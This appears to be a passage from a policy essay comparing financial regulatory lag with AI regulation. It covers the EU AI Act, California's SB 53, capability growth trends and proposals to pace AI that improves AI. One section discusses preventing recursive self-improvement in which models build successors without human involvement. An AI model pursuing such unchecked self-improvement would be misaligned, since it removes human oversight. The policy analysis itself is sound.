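Lall makes a similar argument about large banks and early drafts. Lall traces the use of internal ratings to the Institute of International Finance, which represents the world's largest banks. The institute pressed the Basel Committee on the subject in November 1997, 19 months before the first proposal. Small banks and developing countries mostly learned of the plans from the second draft in 2001. When five developing countries objected in 2002, the Committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the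 whole process".

Lall's theory is about who wins, but it also implies that rules move faster when large banks want them. They wanted the 1996 rule that let them use value-at-risk models, and it went from informal talks to a final text in about a year. They did not want the output floor, and two years after proposing it, the Committee had to postpone its final package because members couldn't agree on the floor's level, according to GlobalCapital's *The beginning of the end for Basel?*

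A rule written quickly may also be weak. In 2010 the Institute forecast that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the big economies by 3.1% by 2015, while the Committee estimated 0.38%. Lall argues that the Institute's campaign is why the minimum was set at only 4.5%. This is somewhat unfair to the Committee, because the conservation buffer raised the total requirement to 7%, compared with 2% before.

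Lall's claim that late changes are hard applies only to bodies like the Basel Committee, whose officials do not answer to voters. The American retreat of 2023–26, in which the proposed increase in capital fell from 16% to 1.4%, therefore does not contradict it. National agencies answer to voters indirectly, and a presidential election came between the two proposals.

### International agreement, courts and computer systems

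The finished rules that put a Basel standard into effect in the EU and the United States had a median drafting lag of seven years, against about two for the other binding rules. International negotiation is the obvious suspect, but splitting the drafting lag in two changes the picture:

| Drafting time in years | Basel Committee, proposal to final text | EU, from then to its own final text | US, from then to its own final text |
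|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Basel III, 2010 package | 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Basel III, 2017 package | 3 | 6.5 | 9+ |

For both Basel III packages, turning the agreement into law took longer than reaching it. Committee members must agree on a text but can apply it at different times, and each has a reason to let others go first. *Basel Under Siege* (Christie, 2025) describes transatlantic anxiety about the last package as mostly a question of who would move first. Jones and Zeitz point to more practical obstacles, particularly in developing countries. The standards are complex and need highly skilled supervisors, and some require new legislation.

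Litigation explains little of the lag directly. No court delayed any of the finished rules before it applied, and American lawsuits cannot account for the EU's 17-year lag. Any delay caused by the threat of a lawsuit is harder to see. Yackee and Yackee found that the average proposal from the National Park Service grew from 1,161 words before 1976 to 3,206 afterwards, and the average final rule from 849 words to 4,014, partly because agencies had to answer public comments in detail. Answering comments takes time, but it also gives the public reasons for the decision.

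Banks and exchanges most often attribute the lag to firms' need to build systems. That need mainly affects the waiting lag, which is only 17% of the total, and some of the waiting lag had other causes. It was the deciding factor in MiFID II's extra year and in much of the audit trail's delay, but it does not explain why regulators took three to seven years to propose most of the rules.

### The case for waiting

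The best argument for delay starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. A rule written that early may target the wrong features. For instance, lawmakers designed MiCA's limits on payments with foreign-currency stablecoins in response to Libra, which never launched.

Waiting therefore has value. Suppose a new practice will cause one of two equally likely harms, each costing €10 billion a year, and a rule can prevent only one of them. If the regulator acts today, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong rule. If replacing that rule takes eight years, the expected cost of acting today is half of €80 billion, or €40 billion. Waiting two years until the harm is clear and then acting costs €20 billion, so waiting is better. But if the regulator could replace a wrong rule in two years, the expected cost of acting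 today would be only €10 billion, and it should not wait.

So the value of waiting depends on how slowly regulators correct their mistakes. The agencies took 15 years to revise their 2011 guidance on model risk, and a regulator that expects a text to stay in force that long has good reason to write it carefully. Faster revision would weaken the case for a long recognition lag.

The example also assumes that the regulator learns something by waiting, which is least true of rare disasters. If a practice has a 5% chance of causing a crisis in any year, the chance of one within a lag of 9.5 years is 39%. If none occurs, the regulator may conclude that the practice is safe. Over the 17 years that the EU took to limit internal models, the chance of a crisis would be 58%.

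People may learn less than they expect even from a crisis. Almost a decade after the post-crisis reforms, researchers still disagreed about whether major measures such as mandatory clearing of derivatives had made finance safer, according to ECGI's summary.

### What 2008 showed about the cost

In the crisis of 2007–09, American unemployment reached 10%, the main share indices fell by half and nearly nine million US families lost their homes, according to ECGI. Slow regulators are not to blame for all of this damage. If banks' heavy short-term borrowing became common around mid-2004, even the shortest lag of any binding rule in the table, 3.4 years, would have delayed a rule until late 2007, after the crisis had begun. The legal scholar Roberta Romano also argues that laws made in a panic are often bad.

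With value-at-risk, by contrast, the warning came a decade before the losses. In December 1998 the International Monetary Fund criticised value-at-risk models for paying too little attention to extreme events. Lall notes that around the same time Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported trading losses above its one-day 99% figure on five days in a single quarter, when fewer than one such day would be expected. The Basel Committee, which was then drafting Basel II, kept the method.

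The Committee's 2009 repair took about three years from proposal to application in the EU. At that pace, a similar repair proposed soon after the 1998 warning would have applied by about 2002. Banks would then have had more capital against their trading losses when the housing bust came, though the repair would not have prevented the bust. Regulators already had the information that waiting is supposed to provide, so the Collingridge dilemma does not justify this delay. The EU is due to replace the 1996 method itself in January 2027, 28 years after the warning.

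## What the lag means for AI oversight

A lag of about a decade matters more for a technology that changes quickly than for one that barely changes. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reported in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in three years (4 doublings) and about 645-fold in seven (9.3 doublings).

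### How much AI could change during a lag

Chip sales show how much computing power companies are adding, and other measures track what AI models can do with it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the "time horizon", which is the length of software task a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole series and about every 131 days since 2023.

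The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

| Measure | Pace | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Doubles every 9 months | × 16 | × 645 |
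| Capacity to run AI agents | × 4.6 in the latest year | × 97 | × 44,000 |
| Time horizon, whole series | Doubles every 197 days | × 48 | × 8,300 |
| Time horizon, since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | × 333 | × 770,000 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | + 42 points | + 98 points |

The figure for running agents comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and is based on a single year of growth.

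These factors are not forecasts. If the faster time-horizon trend lasted seven years, the length of task a model can do would grow from one hour to about 370 years of full-time human work. Chip sales are already growing more slowly than in 2023, when they rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

### Why the measures disagree

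Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before comparing it with other measures, because the trend is roughly a straight line on that scale. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year while the index gains 14 points, so one doubling corresponds to about five points. Over three years, the same progress can appear as a 42-point gain on the index or a 333-fold increase in task length.

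Neither scale shows how much harder it is to supervise a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

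The time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that systematic errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that smaller uncertainty matters more to a regulator planning years ahead. A factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress, while a 10% change in the doubling time could put the three-year growth factor of 333 anywhere between about 200 and 640.

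Tests also differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every 131 days, that gap is a little under two years. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, so AI may be improving more slowly at real work, rather than following the same trend about two years behind.

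Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In October 2026, METR assessed research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double speed, as much changes during a three-year lag as used to change in six years. The best score on the Epoch index fits a modest acceleration. It reached 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but would have been about 167 if it had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning model.

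Later that month METR researchers said that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had warned in January that its tests contained few tasks the newest models could not do. A regulator that waits for a settled measure of capability could therefore wait a long time.

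### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force in any large Western economy. Its timetable can be measured using the same kinds of dates as the financial rules. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, including deciding who gets a loan. It sorted AI by purpose and set no duties for models that can serve almost any purpose.

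OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. A week later, member states agreed a version that left the Commission to decide how the high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, adding duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead, and the dispute nearly caused the final negotiations to fail in December. The compromise requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. It adds testing, incident reporting and security duties for the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

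The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans started on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, both on time. A code of practice to help developers comply was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking those duties until August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

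Most of the high-risk duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026. A bank that uses AI to judge whether a person is creditworthy would have had to manage the system's risks, keep records and have people oversee it. The provider would have had to show that the system's data was suitable and its accuracy appropriate. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

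Missing technical standards were the main reason. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, without giving a figure or a test. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed it and didn't release the first draft for public comment until October 2025. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

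In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties some months after it had confirmed that standards were ready, with a final deadline. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let banks plan, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. The delay will also have effects beyond 2027, because the duties cover a system already in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Any credit model that a bank installs in the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside them.

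Borrowers still have some protection. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely on it heavily. That law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to contest such decisions but doesn't require the lender's model to meet any standard of accuracy.

### California and New York

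California's SB 53 went from bill to binding law in under a year. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns.

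SB 53 moved quickly partly because a tougher bill had already failed. Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut down their models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after AI companies and investors campaigned against it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The leading developers already had such plans, so they needed few new systems to comply.

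New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office that oversees it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

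Existing powers allowed some governments to act even sooner. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and lifted the ban after OpenAI changed how it informed users. China's rules on generative AI applied from August 2023, four months after the first draft.

### Dates and lags

The table dates the wide use of general-purpose AI to January 2023, when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. For credit scoring it uses October 2019, when two-thirds of the financial firms that replied to a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority were using machine learning. Machine learning spread more slowly in lending than in fraud detection, so the true date may be a year or two later, which would shorten the lag.

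| | Wide use | First formal proposal | Final text | First announced start | Actual start | Full strength | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | January 2023 | April 2021 | July 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | August 2027 | –1.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 years (no slippage) | **2.6 years** |
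| SB 53 | January 2023 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 2 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years (no slippage) | **3 years** |
| RAISE Act | January 2023 | March 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | January 2027 | Due January 2027 | January 2027 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years | 1 year (no slippage) | **4 years**, if the date holds |
| AI Act, credit scoring | About October 2019 | April 2021 | July 2024 | August 2026 | Due December 2027 | Unknown: older systems are exempt | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.4 years (1.3 of slippage) | **8.1 years**, if the date holds |
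| US federal law on frontier AI | January 2023 | None that became law | None | None | Not started | Unknown | – | – | – | **Almost 4 years so far** |

The recognition lag for general-purpose models is negative because the Commission's proposal came before ChatGPT. This makes the EU look faster than it was, since the proposal did not address such models. Counting from Parliament's text of June 2023 instead would give a recognition lag of about five months and leave the total lag unchanged.

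The three laws on general-purpose models have come far more quickly than the median financial rule, which took 9.5 years. They mostly require companies to disclose, document and report, none of which needs a formula. The credit-scoring duties require systems to perform to a certain level, and their lag is already close to the financial median.

### A forecast for a US law

If Congress passed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models) on 1 July 2027, any duty written out in full in the statute could start quickly. California allowed three months between signature and start, and the GENIUS Act allowed 18 months.

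Duties that Congress left to an agency would take longer. The 14 finished financial rules with a public timetable took a median of just over four years from first proposal to application, counting both the drafting and waiting lags, and the middle half took between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Those figures exclude the time an agency would need to write the proposal. The agencies implementing the GENIUS Act took between 7 and 14 months to publish their main proposals. The last column of the table applies the nine-month doubling of chip sales to each wait.

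| Who writes the duties | Basis | Duties start | Growth in quarterly chip sales since July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Same wait as SB 53 | October 2027 | × 1.3 |
| Congress | Same wait as the GENIUS Act | January 2029 | × 4 |
| An agency with a draft ready at once | Fast quarter of financial rules | Early 2030 | × 12 |
| An agency with a draft ready at once | Median financial rule | Autumn 2031 | × 46 |
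| An agency that needs a year to write a draft | Median financial rule | Autumn 2032 | × 117 |
| An agency with a draft ready at once | Slow quarter of financial rules | End of 2034 | × 1,000 |

If a law passes in mid-2027, the best estimate is that duties in the statute would start to apply in mid-2028, after the median waiting lag of one year. For duties left to an agency, the best estimate is 2032, with a plausible range of 2030 to 2035. The Dodd–Frank Act's timeline was similar. Its median rule became final three to six years after the law passed, which here would mean 2030 to 2033, before any wait for the rule to apply. If agency duties started in autumn 2032, the regulatory lag would be almost ten years, counted from January 2023.

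A serious accident could shorten the lag, as the flash crash did for trading halts. But the SEC already had authority over the exchanges, whereas no federal agency has comparable powers over the training of AI models.

### How far the comparison with finance holds

Finance has standing regulators, and the three fastest measures in the five cases all came from a regulator using powers it already had. AI has few standing regulators. The EU set up an AI Office within the European Commission in 2024, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act in their own countries. If this difference matters, AI rules will probably lag the technology by longer than financial rules have.

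Bank supervisors can also demand confidential records. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to study the company's research, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them the way a bank examiner could check a capital ratio.

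Long data series can also slow financial rulemaking. The Basel Committee had years of default records, and it spent years arguing over what they implied for each risk weight. Legislatures have no comparable record of AI accidents to calibrate rules against. This probably makes simple laws such as SB 53 faster to pass, but it makes precise ones, such as a limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure, almost impossible to write for now.

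Repeated crises have also driven financial rules, whereas the AI laws of 2023–25 came without a crisis. A sudden rise in public attention seems to have helped bring the AI laws about. ChatGPT affected the AI Act much as Facebook's Libra plan affected MiCA.

The strongest argument against the comparison is that growth in capability does not make every duty out of date. Stablecoins grew eightfold between the MiCA proposal and the day its stablecoin rules applied, doubling every 15 months, yet the duty to repay holders at face value was as useful at the end as at the start. A duty to report AI accidents or protect whistleblowers should last just as well, so a 645-fold increase in computing power does not make a rule proportionally worse.

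Numbers in a rule go out of date much faster. If the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be about a sixteenth of the largest run three years later. It would then cover many models that lawmakers never meant to include, while more efficient methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Lists of required tests would also go out of date if models came to pass every test.

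AI rules have been delayed much as financial rules were. The infrastructure for the AI Act's high-risk duties was not ready, so lawmakers postponed all of them, as they had postponed MiFID II. Competition with the United States put pressure on the AI Act, as it had on the Basel trading rules, and the Commission presented the postponement as part of a package to cut costs for European business. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and postponed its start at least once, from February to June 2026. US banking agencies have still not issued guidance for banks on generative AI, though the OCC has a framework for its examiners.

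The financial lag is therefore a reasonable guide for AI rules that need technical detail, agency drafting or new compliance systems. Three to four years after the technology comes into wide use is a better estimate for disclosure and reporting duties, which a legislature can write in a few pages.

### Slowing the technology instead

If governments can't make rules faster, they could try to slow the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes AI as moving much faster than politics (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. The median financial rule takes about as long to get from proposal to application.

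*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, end of November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, employee-like access for evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

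The proposed speed limit would bar a company that finishes a significantly more capable model from using it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. The wait would also give evaluators time to test a model before it helps build the next one.

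Anthropic promised to try a voluntary 14-day version. It also disclosed that it had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

Critics argue that the wait is too short. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively.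 Its six-week delay to a training run would gain only two or three days. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

The gain is small partly because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the previous model lets a company do research at twice the normal speed and the new one at three times. In a 75-day wait, the company then does as much research with the previous model as it would in 50 days with the new one, so it loses 25 days. The loss grows with the gap between the two models, so a waiting period delays research most when progress is fastest.

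Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if dangerous capability is six model generations away, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop.

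The disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is useful mainly as practice. If Amodei is right, a few months of testing between model generations could catch most serious problems, and a longer pause would do more harm than good.

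A waiting period could also arrive late, because it needs a law. The length of the wait is easy to write into a statute, but someone has to define "significantly greater capabilities", and outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its own unreleased models. The trading halts of 2010 had a trigger that any exchange could check. If Congress left the AI trigger to a new agency, the waiting period would start around 2032 under the forecast above, while Lifland's estimates assume it starts in January 2027. Anthropic's own 14-day wait needs no law, but it binds only Anthropic, which can end it at any time.

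## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and automatic triggers

Lawmakers who can't write rules faster can still plan for rules becoming outdated. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A scheduled review requires someone to examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force whatever the review finds. An automatic trigger adjusts a requirement, or lets an official adjust it, without a new rulemaking when a measured quantity changes.

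| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Which interval it can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The revision interval, since the text can't outlast the expiry date unexamined |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues unchanged | The revision interval, if lawmakers act on the findings |
| Automatic trigger | A formula moves the requirement, or it stays put until an official moves it | The recognition and drafting lags of later adjustments |

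Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and automatic triggers do not shorten the wait for the first rule. A five-year sunset clause would have made US bank regulators reconsider their 2011 guidance on model risk in 2016 and again in 2021, but they would have issued the original guidance just as late.

### The case for letting crisis laws expire

Roberta Romano makes the fullest argument for putting expiry dates on financial laws in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. She argues that voters and newspapers demand action after a crash, so Congress legislates before anyone knows what went wrong. The law is then hard to change, because a repeal needs both chambers and usually the president. Congress took until 1999 to repeal the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one audit requirement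 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the response to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Romano wants such laws to expire after five or six years, with a procedure to stop Congress from renewing them without thought:

1. The law sets an expiry date and the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks have become safer and whether small businesses pay more for credit.
2. Congress and the president appoint a panel of independent experts, who can demand information from regulators and firms.
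3. The panel recommends repeal, renewal or revision.
4. If the committees in charge don't bring the recommendation or their own version to a vote in time, it goes to the full chamber automatically.

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the premise that crisis laws differ from others. The study covers 25 major banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010, ten of which count as crisis laws because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. In the study, restrictive words include "shall", "must" and "prohibited", and conditional words include "if", "unless" and "except".

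| Average per law | 10 crisis laws | 15 other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |

Banking regulations also grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast in the one or two years after a crisis law as after other laws.

The gap is large, but it is based on ten laws, and one of them, the 848-page Dodd–Frank Act, could account for much of it. The pattern is also uneven. The number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by about 12% a year around the Great Depression and 11% around the crisis of 2007–09, but by only 2.4% around the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. From 1961 to 1976 it grew by 10% a year, with no banking crisis and only one major banking law. Romano doesn't claim that more regulation is necessarily worse. The figures are a reason to review crisis laws, but they don't prove that those laws were mistakes.

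### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the greater danger is that reform wears away. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that financial firms usually win because they are few and well funded, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis briefly gives politicians a reason to organise the investors, and a reform passes. Then attention fades, regulators apply the reform half-heartedly, and legislators cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A sunset clause would put the whole law to a vote just when the industry was strongest again. Coffee also believes that most real flaws in crisis laws disappear fairly quickly without a sunset clause.

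Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in quiet times too, that businesses often disagree with one another, and that if regulators do weaken laws quietly, a public vote is better than leaving the matter to them. Coffee also complains that nobody has shown that sunset clauses work. Romano responds with the example of the American states, 35 of which passed sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews improved some agencies and abolished a few, though no major ones, and many states later gave up the reviews because of the time and cost.

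The two theories predict different histories. Romano's word counts for 1915 to 2015 rise almost continuously, with a few short dips, and don't resemble a sine curve. But a word count can't detect when regulators loosen a rule by changing a number. Since 2025, US regulators have proposed or adopted six rules that would together cut banks' required highest-quality capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). This looks like the erosion Coffee described, and it happened without a sunset clause.

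Had the Dodd–Frank Act included a sunset clause, it would have been due to expire in 2015 or 2016. Regulators were still writing many of its rules then, so the panel would have been judging an unfinished law. Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, controlled both chambers, but to repeal it they needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A sunset clause would have let either chamber end the act by voting down its renewal, or demand large concessions for renewing it. Romano's automatic vote would have forced members to take a position, but they could still have voted to let the act expire.

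### Terrorism insurance, renewed again and again

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, analyses expiring laws in general. Opponents of a temporary law can wait for it to lapse instead of fighting for repeal, so it takes less political effort to maintain between votes and more at renewal. Gersen finds that neither temporary nor permanent laws clearly take less effort overall. The main advantage of a temporary law is better information, because legislators decide again when they know more and the public's fear has had time to fade, and lobbyists who will return at renewal have more reason to be honest. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks and permanent ones where the first decision is probably right. Kysar (2011), by contrast, argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

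The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is Gersen's main test. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged heavily for it. Gwinnett County in Georgia paid more for terrorism insurance than it had paid for all its property insurance the year before. The 2002 act committed the federal government to paying part of insurers' losses from a large attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the programme was explicitly limited to three years to give insurers time to gather data and build the capacity to carry the risk themselves.

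Congress renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now runs to the end of 2027. In 2026 the House voted by 373 to 15 to extend it for another seven years (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to reconcile their thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). If they do, a programme originally set to last three years will last at least 32.

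The renewals did change the programme. The 2005 act raised the total loss at which federal payments begin from $5 million to $100 million over two years, and the 2015 act raised it to $200 million by 2020. Congress revised the law about every four years on average, far more often than bank regulators revised their guidance on models.

But insurers never took the risk back, and the latest renewal looks routine. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, points out that the House bill largely repeats the 2019 structure, although the risk of cyberterrorism is changing quickly and the programme's designers had physical attacks in mind. Gersen's verdict on the early years was mixed. The prospect of a second vote did not make insurers more candid. They told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, unlike natural disasters, even though the industry had spent years asking for similar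 federal help with natural disasters.

Routine renewals can also fail by accident. In December 2014 the Senate adjourned without voting on an extension that the House had passed overwhelmingly. Exclusions that insurers had filed in advance with state regulators took effect automatically, and policyholders lost their cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Congress restored the programme in January 2015. The office was promoting the next extension, so it had reason to stress the damage.

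Sometimes a programme or rule continues past its original expiry date. The CFTC's authorisation expired in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency year after year. Romano notes that temporary provisions in the US tax code are known as "extenders" because Congress usually renews them. The price bands on US shares remained a "pilot" through six extensions.

### Relief from the leverage ratio

A leverage ratio requires capital in proportion to everything a bank owns, however safe. The ratio was 5% for the eight largest American banking groups, and it counted US Treasury bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve, which need no capital under the risk-weighted rules. In March 2020 investors sold Treasuries on a huge scale, and the ratio gave banks a reason not to buy them.

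On 1 April 2020 the Fed let large banking groups leave Treasuries and Fed deposits out of the exposures used to calculate their capital requirement until 31 March 2021. It could act within weeks because it used an interim final rule, which an agency puts into effect immediately and takes comments on afterwards. For a group with $1,000 billion of exposures, including $150 billion of Treasuries and Fed deposits, the requirement would have fallen from $50 billion to $42.5 billion.

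Banks lobbied for an extension. On 19 March 2021 the Fed announced that the relief would end on schedule and that it would soon consult on a permanent change, but the proposal did not appear until June 2025. The final rule, published in December 2025, lowered the required ratio instead of excluding Treasuries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new requirement is 3% plus half of a bank's surcharge for its importance to the financial system. With a 2% surcharge, the bank in the example would need 4%, or $40 billion.

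This sunset clause ended a temporary exemption as planned, and the stricter requirement returned by default. If terrorism insurance expires, a protection disappears. Expiry therefore favours caution when it ends an exemption, but when it ends a restriction it favours the firms that want to escape it, as Coffee feared. Neither kind of expiry guarantees a prompt revision. The Fed acknowledged in March 2021 that the ratio might need adjusting, and the revision took more than four and a half years.

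### A buffer that officials can cut overnight

National authorities can set the countercyclical buffer, the part of Basel III that rises with lending, anywhere between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and higher if they choose. The Basel Committee's guide compares lending to the private sector, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. The difference is the "gap". The guide gives a buffer of zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% when it is 10 or more. In between:

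buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Authorities can depart from the guide. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can raise the capital, but cuts can take effect immediately.

On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut Britain's countercyclical capital buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled an increase to 2% planned for December. It estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Hong Kong announced cuts within a week, and none of them had to write a new rule. Rebuilding took much longer, and the British buffer did not reach 2% until July 2023.

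The Bank of England had a capital buffer to release in the pandemic because it had set one of 1% on its own judgement. Britain's credit-to-GDP gap was far below zero beforehand, so the formula would have set no buffer. The Federal Reserve had the same power but had never raised the American buffer above zero, so it had to change its rules instead, including the leverage ratio.

### Thresholds that follow prices

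Many rules apply only above a fixed sum of money, so inflation brings smaller firms under them over time. After 40 years of 3% inflation, a $10 billion threshold is worth only about $3.1 billion in the dollars of the year it was set. Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that some of the Fed's thresholds had not changed in four decades. EconoTimes reported that the Fed is developing a proposal to update the thresholds in its own regulations every five years. At 3% inflation, a threshold would then lose at most about 14% of its value between updates.

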